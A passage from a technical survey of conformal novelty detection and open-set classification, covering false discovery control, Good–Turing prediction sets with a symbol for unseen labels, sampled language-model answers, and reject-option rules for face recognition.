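Marandon and colleagues used 5,000 reference examples, 1,000 of them for calibration, and test batches of 1,000 inputs with 100 novel ones. With a 10% target, the average shares of novel inputs detected over 100 runs were:

| Data | Isolation Forest, reference data only | AdaDetect with random forest | AdaDetect with support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 45% | 99% | 85% |
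| Credit card fraud | 39% | 85% | 68% |
| Network connections | 56% | 99% | 66% |
| Mammography | 5% | 48% | 43% |
| Musk (molecules) | 0% | 4% | 40% |
| Handwritten digits | 0% | 3% | 52% |

All the methods kept the average share of false alarms at or below 10%. On the digits, a convolutional neural network detected 93% of the outliers as part of AdaDetect but only 3% when trained as a one-class detector on reference data alone. The gain therefore came from using the batch rather than from the type of network.

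The table also shows how much the choice of classifier matters. Trying several and keeping the one that flags the most inputs would break the guarantee. Marandon and colleagues describe a version that chooses a classifier without breaking it, by running a trial first. In the trial, the training part serves as the whole reference sample, split again for training and calibration, and the mixture serves as the test batch. The real test then uses the classifier that flagged the most inputs in the trial.

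### Bounds on the realised share of false alarms

The false discovery rate is the share of flagged inputs that are false alarms, averaged over many batches, so the share in one batch can be much higher. If a batch contains no novel inputs, every flag is a false alarm, and the share is 100% if anything is flagged and 0% otherwise. For such batches, a 10% target only means that the procedure flags something at most a tenth of the time.

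*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) instead bounds the actual share of false alarms among the flagged inputs. The bound holds for the batch at hand, and for every p-value threshold at once, with a probability that the user chooses, such as 90%. The user can therefore look at the results before deciding how many inputs to flag.

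When scores have no ties, the joint distribution of the p-values of known inputs depends only on the numbers of calibration examples and inputs, so the method can simulate it by ranking random numbers. From many simulated batches, it finds a curve G(t) that, with 90% probability, is at least as high as the share of p-values at or below t for every t. So with 90% probability, at most m·G(t) of the inputs flagged in a real batch of m are known, whatever the threshold t. If G(0.01) = 0.02 and 80 of 1,000 inputs have p-values of at most 0.01, the bound is 20 false alarms among the 80 flagged inputs, or 25%.

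Two refinements tighten the bound on false alarms. First, raising the threshold adds at most as many false alarms as flagged inputs, so a good bound at a low threshold also limits the number of false alarms at a higher one. Second, the number of large p-values gives an upper limit on the number of known inputs in the batch, much as it gave a lower bound on π in the previous section.

In a simulation with 1,000 calibration examples and 1,000 test inputs, a tenth of them outliers, the bound held at every threshold in 96 of 100 runs, above the target of 90%. Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain had already derived bounds of this kind in *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (2023). Their bound is a straight line a fixed distance above t, so it is loose at the low thresholds that most users choose. Song and colleagues' bound follows the actual variation more closely.

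Their experiment on drug candidates shows why it is useful to be able to choose a threshold after seeing the results. A hypothetical analyst starts with an FDR target of 5% and raises it five percentage points at a time until the procedure selects at least 5% of the candidates. The actual share of false selections exceeded the final target but stayed below the new bound. Because the bound holds at all thresholds, it is looser than necessary at any one of them. It also requires known test inputs to be exchangeable with the calibration examples.

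### One pooled test or one test per class

The pooled test treats a known input as a draw from P, which depends on the proportions of the known classes. If those proportions change, known inputs no longer follow P, even if the distribution within each class stays the same.

Suppose class A makes up 90% of the reference sample and class B 10%, and that 2% of A and 32% of B score above the pooled cutoff. The false alarm rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%. If class B grows to half of the known inputs, the rate rises to 17% even if no input is novel, and the limit on false discoveries no longer holds. AdaDetect can make this worse, because its classifier picks out anything more common in the batch than in the reference sample, which now includes members of B.

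Per-class tests do not have this problem, because they falsely flag a member of B with probability at most α whether B makes up 10% of the known inputs or all of them. The pooled test does not limit the false alarm rate for each class, even when proportions stay fixed. If its overall false alarm rate is 5%, a class that makes up 5% of the reference sample could have all its members rejected and account for every false alarm.

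Pooling helps with rare classes. If a gallery has 1,000 people and five calibration photographs of each, per-class tests at α = 0.1 cannot reject anyone, but a pooled test can use all 5,000 photographs. The pooled test is therefore the natural choice when there are many small classes and their proportions are stable.

A user might try to combine the advantages by applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to each input's largest per-class p-value. This p-value is valid for every known input, whatever the class proportions. But the proofs of positive dependence above assume a single shared calibration set, so they do not cover the largest of several p-values from different sets. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure works under any dependence, but it divides the target by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For 1,000 inputs, this reduces a 10% target to 1.3%. With 200 calibration examples per class, the procedure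 would then have to flag at least 373 inputs or none.

Reweighting the calibration examples to match the new class proportions could correct the pooled test if the user can estimate those proportions. However, Hennhöfer and Preisach note that weighted p-values need a different selection procedure because they may lose their positive dependence. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) addresses a related weakness of pooling by using p-values for inputs with values that are unusual only given the other variables.

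The pooled test also doesn't indicate which label an input should get. A user who wants labels has to run a classifier on the inputs that pass, and Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that a coverage guarantee for all inputs may not hold for a selected group. The loss of coverage is small if the test removes few known inputs. If it removes 5% of them and the prediction sets omit the true label for 5% of all known inputs, the sets omit the true label for at most 5.3% of the known inputs that pass.

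### Choosing between false discovery control and coverage

When a system identifies people at a door, class-conditional coverage of 95% means that an enrolled person's prediction set has at most a 5% chance of omitting their name, whoever else arrives that day. False discovery control limits the expected share of enrolled people among those the system stops as unknown, so the guard who questions everyone stopped spends less time on false alarms.

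Under false discovery control, an enrolled person's chance of being stopped depends on how many strangers are in the crowd. Suppose 1,000 people arrive, the target false discovery rate is 10% and the detector spots every stranger. With ten strangers, the p-value threshold is about 0.001, and the procedure stops about one enrolled person in 900. With 500 strangers, the threshold rises to about 0.05, and the procedure stops about one enrolled person in 19. The procedure still meets the 10% target in the second case because it stops so many strangers that the 26 false alarms are a small share of all stops.

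Because each result depends on the whole batch, the procedure also can't give any results until all the inputs have arrived. This suits an astronomer who collects a night's observations and then books telescope time for the strangest objects, or a bank that reviews suspicious payments at the end of the day. A door camera has to produce a result for each person on arrival, so a fixed miss level for each class suits it better.

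Neither guarantee limits the number of missed novel inputs. In the normal example where a tenth of inputs are novel, moving from a 5% false alarm rate to a 10% FDR target cuts the false alarms among 1,000 inputs from 45 to 2 but raises the number of missed novel inputs from 36 to 80. The detection guarantee of Liu and colleagues better suits a hospital screening for a new disease, where missing a case is far worse than making an unnecessary check, if the hospital can put an upper limit on the share of inputs that are novel.

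## Prediction sets with a symbol for unseen classes

A prediction set can include the joker (⊛), a symbol for every label not yet observed, so that the coverage guarantee also applies to inputs with new labels. Xie, Liang and colleagues decide when a set needs the joker by counting the labels that appear only once in the data. They first named this approach conformal Good–Turing classification in a three-page conference abstract, *Conformal Classification with New Labels* (2025).

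The method assumes exchangeable data, so it suits classes that are missing from the training data because they are rare, like the botanist's new species, but not classes that appear because the data distribution has changed.

### How much coverage ordinary sets lose

The missing mass μ is the probability that the next example carries a label not yet observed. If an ordinary conformal method treats the labels in its n examples as the complete list, then

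1 − α − μ ≤ coverage ≤ min(1 − α + 1/(n + 1), 1 − μ).

The lower bound holds because the set omits a known label with probability at most α and always omits a new one. The upper bound combines the usual limit for untied scores and the earlier limit for sets that contain only known labels. At α = 0.1, a missing mass of 2% lowers coverage by at most two percentage points.

Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a Dirichlet process, a standard model for a sequence of labels with no fixed list. After n labels, the next one is new with probability θ/(θ + n), where θ controls how often new labels appear. Otherwise it repeats an earlier label, with probability proportional to how often that label has occurred. If θ = n, the next label is new half the time, so sets with nominal coverage of 90% have actual coverage between 40% and 50%. More data reduce the problem. With θ = 100, the probability of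 a new label is 50% after 100 examples, 10% after 900 and 1% after 9,900.

### The Good–Turing p-value

To keep the sets informative, the method leaves the joker out when there is enough evidence that the next label is already known. The evidence comes from M₁, the number of labels that appear exactly once in the data, called singletons. The p-value for the hypothesis that the next label is new is

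p = (M₁ + 1)/(n + 1).

To see why this works, suppose the botanist has identified 1,000 plants and adds the next one, making 1,001. Let S be the number of species with exactly one plant in this larger collection. The last plant belongs to a new species exactly when it is one of those S plants. Under exchangeability, each of the 1,001 plants is equally likely to be the last, so the last plant is a new species with probability S/1,001. When it is, the first 1,000 plants contain S − 1 singletons, and the p-value is also S/1,001.

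Now take any threshold u. If S/1,001 is above u, a new species cannot have a p-value of u or less. If S/1,001 is at most u, the last plant is new with probability S/1,001, which is no more than u. Either way,

P(the label is new and p ≤ u) ≤ u.

This limits the share of all inputs that are new and have a low p-value, but as many as 100% of the new inputs can still have a low p-value.

The formula is nearly the same as M₁/n, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass. Xie and colleagues prove that no valid p-value computed from the label counts alone, without random numbers, can be smaller than the one this formula gives.

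Suppose the botanist allows a budget of 0.05 for this test, so the method leaves out the joker when p ≤ 0.05. With 40 singletons among the 1,000 plants, p = 41/1,001, or 0.041, and the method leaves the joker out of every set. It then misses every new species, but only about 4% of plants belong to one. With 200 singletons, p = 0.201, and every set includes the joker.

### Adding evidence from the input

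The counts give the same p-value to every input, even though some plants look exactly like a common species. A refined version uses a score s(x) that is higher for inputs resembling those whose labels appear at least twice. Its p-value is

p = (1 + number of singletons with a score of at least s(x)) / (n + 1).

With 200 singletons and a budget of 0.05, the prediction set now leaves out the joker only if 49 or fewer singletons score at least as high as the test input, because 50/1,001 is just under 0.05 and 51/1,001 is above it.

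If the test label is new, the test input and the 200 singletons are 201 examples whose labels each occur once in the enlarged sample. The test input is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 201 among them, so the method leaves out the joker for about 25% of new species. About a fifth of plants are new, so this happens for about 5% of all plants, which is the whole budget. These rates hold however bad the score is. A good score helps with known species, because common ones then rank above most singletons and the method leaves out the joker for them much more often.

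The score must not treat the singletons differently from a new test input. Xie and colleagues therefore train a one-class classifier only on examples whose labels appear at least twice. In their experiments, the classifier is usually a local outlier factor model, which compares the density of the data around an input with the density around its neighbours. They also considered breaking ties with random numbers instead of a score. This gives the same error rate for new labels, but drops the joker just as often for new labels as for known ones.

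### Choosing between known labels and the joker

A second test looks for evidence that the label is new, in which case the set can omit every known label. It starts with a separate p-value for each number of times k that the test label might have appeared already:

p_k = ((k + 1)M_{k+1} + k + 1)/(n + 1),

where M_{k+1} is the number of labels that appear exactly k + 1 times. Setting k = 0 gives the p-value for a new label. The argument is the same as before. If the test label has appeared k times, adding the test example makes it one of the labels that appear k + 1 times, and the numerator counts all the examples with such labels.

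The method divides each p_k by a fixed weight c_k and takes the largest result over the values of k that occur in the data. The weights sum to at most one, which keeps the combined p-value valid. By default they are proportional to k^(−1.6), so most of the weight goes to rare labels.

This second test has power only when almost every label is rare. If 1,000 examples have 1,000 different labels, the combined p-value is about 0.005, which is strong evidence that the next label is also new. If 950 labels appear once and 25 appear twice, the p-value rises to about 0.12. In most applications, prediction sets will therefore include the joker alongside known labels rather than in place of them.

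The user divides α into three budgets: α_class for errors in the ordinary conformal set, α_unseen for wrongly ruling out a new label, and α_seen for wrongly ruling out all known labels. The prediction set is then:

- the ordinary set of known labels, if the tests rule out a new label but not a known one;
- the joker alone, if they rule out a known label but not a new one;
- the ordinary set plus the joker in all other cases.

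The coverage proof adds up bounds on the probability of each way this rule can fail. The set misses a new label only if it lacks the joker, which happens only if the first test wrongly rules out a new label, with probability at most α_unseen. The set misses a known label only if the ordinary set omits it, with probability at most α_class, or if the second test wrongly discards all known labels, with probability at most α_seen. The total is at most α. The proof does not require independent tests or an accurate classifier, and the ordinary set can come from any conformal method.

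The rule also works when the user knows how many labels exist but not what they all are. Suppose a forest holds 20 species and the botanist has 1,000 plants. At most 20 species can be singletons, so the first p-value is at most 21/1,001, or 0.021. If α = 0.1, the botanist can set α_unseen to 0.021, α_class to 0.079 and α_seen to zero. No set then contains the joker, and overall coverage is still at least 90%, even if some species are missing from the sample.

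### Spending the whole error budget

With fixed budgets, coverage tends to be higher than necessary. In the case with 40 singletons, α = 0.1, α_class = 0.05, α_unseen = 0.05 and α_seen = 0, about 4.1% of inputs have new labels, so missing all of them uses 4.1 of the 5 percentage points allowed by α_unseen. Part of the classification budget also goes unused, because the ordinary set can omit a known label only for the other 95.9% of inputs.

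Xie and colleagues correct both with the estimated missing mass μ̂ = (M₁ + 1)/(n + 1). They cap α_unseen at μ̂, give any surplus to classification, and divide the classification budget by the estimated share of inputs with known labels:

α_class = (α − min(α_unseen, μ̂) − α_seen)/(1 − μ̂).

In the example, the classification level rises from 0.05 to (0.1 − 0.041)/(1 − 0.041), or about 0.062, so the sets of known labels shrink. With 200 singletons, the full α_unseen budget stays in use and the classification level is 0.05/0.799, or about 0.063.

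The adjustment pushes the classification level above α whenever the budget for missing new labels is below α times the missing mass. If a third of inputs have new labels, α = 0.2 and α_unseen = 0.03, the classification level is about 0.25. The target is still 80% coverage over all inputs, but because the joker covers most inputs with new labels, sets for inputs with known labels may omit the correct label about a quarter of the time. A door system that must recognise enrolled people at least 80% of the time needs a class-conditional guarantee instead.

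The adjustment also weakens the theoretical guarantee, which now assumes that if a new label were among the candidates for a conformal set, the set would omit it at least as often as it omits known labels. This is plausible because the classifier has no training examples of a new label. Even under this assumption, the guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, and only if the Good–Turing estimate approaches the true missing mass, as it does for independent draws.

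The user must also choose how to divide α. A larger α_unseen removes jokers, while a larger α_class removes known labels. Xie and colleagues choose the division by cross-validation, which tries each option on held-out parts of the data. They minimise a weighted sum, with equal weights by default, of the number of known labels relative to an ordinary conformal set and the share of inputs that have a known label but still receive a joker. The finite-sample proof assumes a division fixed in advance, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a finite-sample guarantee for a division chosen from the data remains an open problem. The proof therefore does not cover the version that performs best, which uses both the adjustment and cross-validation.

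### Keeping rare labels for training

A random split into training and calibration sets wastes rare examples. If a person's only photograph in the gallery goes to the calibration set, the classifier cannot learn that person's face, and the photograph gets a very bad conformal score. If the share of such calibration examples exceeds α_class, the cutoff rises until the prediction sets contain many labels that the classifier has never learned.

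Selective splitting instead puts every singleton in the training set and assigns each remaining example to the calibration set with fixed probability ϱ. This breaks exchangeability because the calibration set contains no singletons, while a test input may well have a label with only one example.

Weighting the points can correct for this. The usual ranking argument works because, given the calibration examples and the test input together, each point was equally likely to be the test input. After a selective split, these probabilities differ but are easy to calculate. For each candidate label y, the method calculates how probable the observed split would have been if calibration example j had been swapped with the test input, labelled y. The weight of example j is this probability divided by the sum of the corresponding probabilities for all calibration examples and the test input. The method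 keeps y if the test input and the calibration examples that score at least as badly have a total weight above α_class.

With ϱ = 0.1 and a candidate label that has at least two examples, most calibration examples have the same weight as the test input. If a label appears exactly twice, once in training and once in calibration, its calibration example has 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times that weight. If both examples are in calibration and the label is not the candidate label, each has zero weight, because swapping one out would leave the other as a singleton in the calibration set, which the rule forbids.

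For any fixed splitting rule, the weighted set omits a known label for at most a share α_class of inputs. In practice, Xie and colleagues choose ϱ after counting the singletons, which falls slightly outside the theorem. Unequal weights also make a calibration set behave like a smaller one. The effective size was at least 91% of the actual size in all their settings when a tenth of the data was used for calibration, but it fell to 50% when half was used and many labels were rare.

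Selective splitting can help in ordinary classification too, but coverage of a rare class may fall because the cutoff depends mostly on common ones. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, 2026) addresses this problem with methods that trade set size against class-conditional coverage. To improve macro-coverage, one method adjusts class probabilities for how common each class is. The tests used two photograph collections, one with 1,081 classes and the other with 8,142.

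### Simulated labels

Xie and colleagues first drew 2,000 labelled examples from a Dirichlet process, with θ between 12 and 1,500, so that between 0.6% and 43% of test labels were new. Each class was a tight cluster in three dimensions. Coverage of ordinary conformal sets fell as new labels became more common, while coverage of the adjusted joker method with selective splitting stayed close to the 90% target throughout.

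At θ = 1,000, a third of test labels are new, so ordinary sets can cover at most 67% of inputs. Among inputs whose labels had appeared once or never, the joker method covered 88% to 92%, compared with 33% to 40% for ordinary sets. With up to 400 calibration examples, joker sets contained on average fewer than two known labels after a selective split, and between 28 and 113 after a random split.

Using about 10% of the data for calibration worked well. Raising the number of calibration examples from 100 to 1,000 reduced the standard deviation of coverage only from 2.0 to 1.2 percentage points, and it made the prediction sets larger because it left 900 fewer examples for training.

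Prediction sets included the joker least often when the p-value for a new label used the input's features. Adding random numbers to the count-based p-value helped only slightly. Even the best version included the joker more often than new labels occurred, because some inputs with known labels looked as if they could have new ones.

At θ = 12, the other end of the range, the estimated missing mass was so small that the method never used the joker and therefore missed every new label. Overall coverage hardly changed, because inputs with labels seen once or never made up only 1.2% of the test set. The guarantee doesn't protect a user here who cares most about the rarest cases, such as a doctor looking for an undescribed disease.

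### Photographs of faces

The second test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Xie and colleagues picked 2,000 people at random, converted each photograph into numerical features with an existing face-recognition network, and used between 2,000 and 6,000 photographs as labelled data. The coverage target was 80%.

With 2,000 labelled photographs, 33% of test images showed someone who had not appeared before, so ordinary prediction sets could reach at most 67% coverage. The Good–Turing estimate of this share was about right, because roughly a third of the labelled photographs showed a person who appeared only once. The adjusted joker method reached 80% coverage with 1.8 known labels per set. With 6,000 photographs, only 5% of test images showed new people, and the method again reached 80% coverage, with 1.7 known labels per set.

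These averages combine very different results for known and new people. With 2,000 photographs, the joker appeared in 77% of all sets and 92% of the sets for new people. Out of 1,000 visitors, about 330 would be new, and about 304 of them would get a joker. About 466 of the 670 known people would also get one, so a joker alone would be weak evidence that someone is new. The same figures imply that the set contained the correct name for only about 74% of known people.

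With 6,000 photographs, the joker appeared in 18% of all sets and in only 55% of the sets for new people. The correct name appeared in about 81% of the sets for known people, a higher share than before. Overall coverage was 80% in both cases, although the chance that a new person's set included the joker was very different.

### Calibrating the "unknown" output of an open-set classifier

Systems such as OpenMax produce a probability for "unknown", so a possibly simpler approach is to treat "unknown" as one more label and apply split conformal prediction. Calibration examples whose labels are missing from the training part receive the label "unknown". Under exchangeability, prediction sets built from the enlarged set of labels meet the overall coverage target, as those from the joker method do with fixed budgets.

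The difference is that "unknown" stands for every label outside the training part, including people whose only photographs went to calibration. The gallery has pictures of these people, but the prediction set doesn't show which of them might be at the door. Selective splitting would remove most of these labels, but the method needs them to calibrate "unknown" because they are its only examples of unknown people.

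Many open-set classifiers rank inputs by novelty reasonably well but assign badly calibrated probabilities to "unknown". Xie and colleagues improve these probabilities by fitting an increasing curve that converts each novelty score into the probability that the input's label is new. They then rescale the curve so that the average probability matches the Good–Turing estimate.

The table compares several versions on the face data. In each cell, the first figure is for 2,000 labelled photographs and the second for 6,000. When a set contains "unknown", the number of known labels includes everyone who appears only in the calibration part. For the joker method, "New people covered" refers to people absent from all the labelled data, while for the others it refers to people absent from the training part. All the methods reached about 80% coverage.

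| Method | Known labels per set | Sets with joker or "unknown" | New people covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joker method, adjusted | 1.8 / 1.7 | 77% / 18% | 92% / 55% |
| Distance to nearest photograph, with fitted curve | 32.6 / 6.7 | 45% / 15% | 80% / 83% |
| Same chance of "unknown" for every input | 68.8 / 2.1 | 98% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Highest class probability, uncorrected | 69.6 / 36.1 | 99% / 97% | 99% / 99% |
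| OpenMax, simplified | 70.0 / 66.2 | 99% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

The joker method produces by far the smallest sets by this measure, but most of the difference comes from how the comparison counts "unknown". With 2,000 photographs, each appearance of "unknown" adds about 70 names to the size of a set. Without those added names, the sets based on the nearest photograph would contain only one or two names on average.

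A guard who treats "unknown" as a single answer might therefore prefer the nearest-photograph version. With 6,000 photographs, it used "unknown" slightly less often than the joker method used the joker, yet covered 83% of new people instead of 55%. However, about 2% of visitors would count as unknown even though the gallery has a photograph of them. The joker method is clearly better for someone who needs the name of every known person who could be a match, such as an investigator.

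The choice of novelty score may explain part of the gap in detection. The distance to the nearest photograph separated new people from known ones with an AUC of 93% to 95%, compared with 78% to 82% for a local outlier factor model like the one in the joker method. The joker method's guarantee holds for any one-class score trained on labels that appear at least twice, so a distance score might improve its results.

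When new people were very rare, the methods gave nearly identical sets. None of them used the joker or "unknown", and all of them missed every new person.

### Answers that a language model has not given

A language model can produce too many different answers for any method to test them all. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) therefore sample several answers to the same question and build a prediction set from those. If the correct answer is not among them, the set is still correct if it includes a symbol called "Everything Else".

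In this setting, each question has its own missing mass, which is the probability that the next answer differs from all those sampled so far. After t samples, the Good–Turing estimate is N₁/t, where N₁ is the number of answers that have appeared exactly once. For example, if ten samples give one answer five times, another twice and three others once each, the estimated missing mass is 3/10.

Each sample takes computing time, so the method also estimates how much the next one would reduce the missing mass. This estimate is 2N₂/t², where N₂ is the number of answers that have appeared exactly twice. In the example it is 2/100, so an eleventh sample would reduce the missing mass by about two percentage points.

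Noorani and colleagues prove that, if the model's answers follow the true distribution, the best way to divide a fixed number of samples among questions is to sample each question until the reduction in missing mass from one more sample falls to a common threshold. Otherwise, moving a sample from a question where it helps little to one where it helps more would lower the average missing mass. Their printed algorithm reverses the inequality in the stopping condition. The rule needs a minimum number of samples because the estimated reduction is zero until some answer has appeared exactly twice.

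Split conformal calibration on questions with known answers then sets a score cutoff, and the prediction set includes every candidate with a score at or below it. A sampled answer with estimated probability p has a score of 1 − p, and Everything Else has a score of 2 minus the estimated missing mass. Sampled answers therefore enter the set before Everything Else, which enters only if the cutoff is at least 1. As the cutoff rises, Everything Else enters first for the questions with the largest estimated missing mass. The coverage guarantee requires exchangeable questions but not a good model.

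The Good–Turing estimate measures the probability that the model's next sample would be a new answer, which can differ greatly from the probability that the model is wrong. If all 20 samples give the same wrong answer, the estimated missing mass is zero even though the correct answer is missing. The calibration score for that question is then 2, the highest possible. If more than a fraction α of calibration questions are like this, the cutoff is 2 and every prediction set includes Everything Else. The sets still meet the coverage guarantee, but they are uninformative.

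Noorani and colleagues used two older language models, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral 8x7B, to compare their method with two earlier methods, Conformal Language Modeling and SCOPE-Gen. The earlier methods had no symbol for unseen answers, so they added one for the comparison. All three methods used the same average number of samples. The table shows the share of sets that contained Everything Else.

| Task | Coverage target | Conformal Language Modeling | SCOPE-Gen | Noorani and colleagues |
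|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming shapes from drawing commands | 60% | 40% | 38% | 7% |
| School mathematics problems | 95% | 70% | 61% | 16% |
| Questions about dates | 70% | 32% | 51% | 25% |

The new method met its coverage target on all three tasks and used the symbol least often. Its advantage on dates is small compared with the variation between random splits of the data, which had standard deviations of 8 to 11 percentage points. Each task had only 250 or 300 questions, half of them used for calibration.

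The experiments count any set with Everything Else as correct, but if the true label is known, a set with the joker must also contain that label to count as correct. The results also depend on which differently worded answers are treated as the same, which Noorani and colleagues used a language model to decide. If the model treats two wordings of one answer as different, it can create false singletons and inflate the missing mass.

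Noorani and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates can be noisy with very few samples. Some of their experiments on school mathematics used an average of seven samples per question. With seven samples, one extra singleton raises the estimated missing mass by 14 percentage points.

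## What to do with a rejected input

A classifier may reject an input because several known labels fit (ambiguity) or because none does (novelty). *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces ambiguity to overlapping classes or wrong training labels, and novelty to rare inputs or a change since training. The follow-up also differs. A guard who receives two names can compare the visitor with two gallery photographs, but a guard who receives an empty set has no candidates to check.

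Some users act only on sets with exactly one label and check everything else by hand. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues study how often those single labels are wrong when there are two classes, both known. An empty set is always an error and a two-label set never is, so the one-label sets account for all the remaining errors:

error rate of one-label sets = (α − share of empty sets) / (share of one-label sets).

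If α = 0.10 and 4% of sets are empty while 80% have one label, then 7.5% of the single labels are wrong. Novel inputs invalidate this calculation, because any single label given to one of them is wrong.

### Chow's rule

The standard rule for deciding when to abstain goes back to C. K. Chow's work of 1957 and 1970. Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a correct label costs nothing and abstaining costs d. If the most likely class has probability p, predicting it costs 1 − p on average. Predicting is therefore cheaper than abstaining when

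p > 1 − d.

With K classes the top probability is at least 1/K, so abstaining never pays if d is above (K − 1)/K.

For the two equally common classes centred at 0 and 4, with d = 0.2, the rule predicts only when the top probability exceeds 0.8, so it abstains between 1.65 and 2.35. About 4% of inputs from these classes fall in this range. Abstaining on them reduces the share of inputs given a wrong label from 2.3% to 0.9%. The average loss, which includes d for each abstention, drops from 0.023 to 0.017.

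Chow's rule still labels the input at −10 for any realistic value of d, because the top probability there is almost exactly one. The rule assumes that the input belongs to a known class, so it handles ambiguity but not novelty. Wang and Qiao point out that research on classifiers with a reject option typically considers only ambiguity.

*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the top probability carries no information about novelty. Suppose there are ten known classes, and each input, if it is not novel, is equally likely to belong to any of them. The top probability is then 0.1 for every input, whether its chance of being novel is 1% or 99%. A threshold on the top probability must therefore accept or reject all of these inputs together.

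### Combining the two costs

Narasimhan and colleagues derive the best rule when some inputs are novel. Keep the cost of a wrong label on a known input at 1 and the cost of rejecting a known input at d. Let c be the extra cost of labelling a novel input instead of rejecting it. In the earlier notation, with f as the density of all known inputs, their rule amounts to rejecting x when

(1 − p) + c · (π/(1 − π)) · e(x)/f(x) > d.

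The left-hand side adds the risk of choosing the wrong known class to the risk that the input is novel. Without novel inputs, the rule reduces to Chow's rule. If errors among the known classes have zero loss, it becomes the density-ratio test of the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

Now suppose a tenth of inputs are novel and follow N(−10,1), with c = 1 and d = 0.2. The rule still withholds a label between 1.65 and 2.35, but it also rejects everything below −4.99. Raising c to 100 moves that boundary only to −4.53, because the novel and known classes are so far apart that few inputs are in doubt. c matters much more when the classes overlap. With p = 0.95, e(x)/f(x) = 4 and c = 5, the decision depends on how common novel inputs are. If 1% of inputs are novel, the left-hand side is 0.25 and the rule rejects the input. If 0.1% are novel, it is only 0.07 and the rule labels the input.

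A user therefore needs some idea of π to apply the rule. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, avoid this by requiring the system to accept a minimum share of known inputs. Their best rule has the same form, the classifier's expected error plus a weight times e(x)/f(x), but the user's targets determine the weight, so the rule doesn't require π. The density ratio is still unknown, and Franc and colleagues prove that no algorithm given only known-class data can learn a nearly optimal rule for every possible pair of distributions. This extends Fang and colleagues' result on detection. Franc and colleagues estimate the ratio from an unlabelled mixture of known and novel inputs.

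Without such a mixture, users have to replace the ratio with a novelty score, and a poor score can be worse than none. Narasimhan and colleagues tested two scores with ImageNet as the known data and eight collections of novel images. They measured the average penalty for errors on accepted images across rejection rates, with an accepted novel image penalized three times as heavily as a misclassified known one. A score based on unusual directions in the network's features made the combined rule better than the top probability alone on five collections and worse on three. With the other score, the combined rule was worse on all eight.

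Extra data can also hurt performance. In tests on CIFAR-100, Narasimhan and colleagues trained one version on a mixture whose novel images came from a different source than the test images. That version often did worse than versions trained only on known classes.

### One threshold or two

A simpler design uses separate thresholds for novelty and for confidence in the label, and accepts an input only if it passes both. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, found that this helped clearly when novel images were very different from known ones, but only marginally when they were similar. Their main measure is computed with the pair of thresholds that scores best on the evaluation data. Two thresholds can never score worse than one on this measure, so a small gain is weak evidence that the second threshold helps.

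*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) also finds that confidence thresholds and novelty detectors help with different inputs, in this case brain recordings. A confidence threshold improved accuracy on ordinary recordings, but only the novelty detector protected effectively against recordings with an altered sampling rate. On a mixture of the two, the detector accepted 49.5% of recordings and raised accuracy from 67.5% to 80.7%. Using the threshold and detector together gave the highest accuracy overall. The altered recordings contain a changed signal rather than a new class, so the result provides little evidence about detecting new conditions.

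Two thresholds are not quite optimal, because an input that is moderately doubtful by both measures can pass both tests even though its combined risk is too high. But they preserve the reason for rejection, which matters if the follow-ups have different costs.

Suppose admitting a stranger under an enrolled person's name costs 5 and confusing two enrolled people costs 1. The guard can compare the visitor with the gallery for 0.1, which always identifies an enrolled person but never exposes a stranger. A full identity check costs 0.5 and settles everything. Let q be the probability that the visitor is a stranger, and p the probability of the top name if the visitor is enrolled. The expected costs are:

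| Visitor | Accept the top name | Compare with gallery | Full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.01, p = 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| q = 0.30, p = 0.99 | 1.51 | 1.60 | 0.50 |
| q = 0.05, p = 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The action that takes the least effort is different for each visitor. If the system reported only "rejected", the guard would have to treat the first two alike. With a set containing two names and the joker, the guard would at least know that comparing photographs may not be enough.

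### The risk of the decision already taken

A rejection can be a mistake. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) estimates how likely each decision is to be wrong, so that a person can review the riskiest ones. It distinguishes three errors: accepting someone who isn't enrolled, rejecting an enrolled person, and giving an enrolled person the wrong name.

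Let P₀ be the estimated probability that the person is a stranger. If the system accepts the person, P₀ is the risk of admitting a stranger, and the total probability of all names other than the one assigned is the risk of misidentification. If the system rejects the person, the risk of rejecting a known person is 1 − P₀. When the risks are weighted equally, their sum is the probability that the decision is wrong, which is the quantity in Chow's rule.

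This calculation can fail on a badly blurred photograph of an enrolled person. The photograph's features may lie far from those of everyone in the gallery, so P₀ is close to one and the rejection appears safe. Erlygin and colleagues add a fourth term that is large when a rejected photograph is too unclear to identify any particular face. Their method, MPRisk, weights the four terms using validation data.

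The table shows results on IJB-C, a face-recognition benchmark. The scores measure how much the system's F1, which combines precision and recall, improves as users remove the decisions with the highest estimated risk. Ranking the decisions perfectly by risk scores 1, and ranking them randomly scores 0. HolUE is an earlier method that also learns from validation data.

| Share of strangers accepted | Highest class probability | HolUE | MPRisk, equal weights | MPRisk, tuned weights |
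|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.91 |

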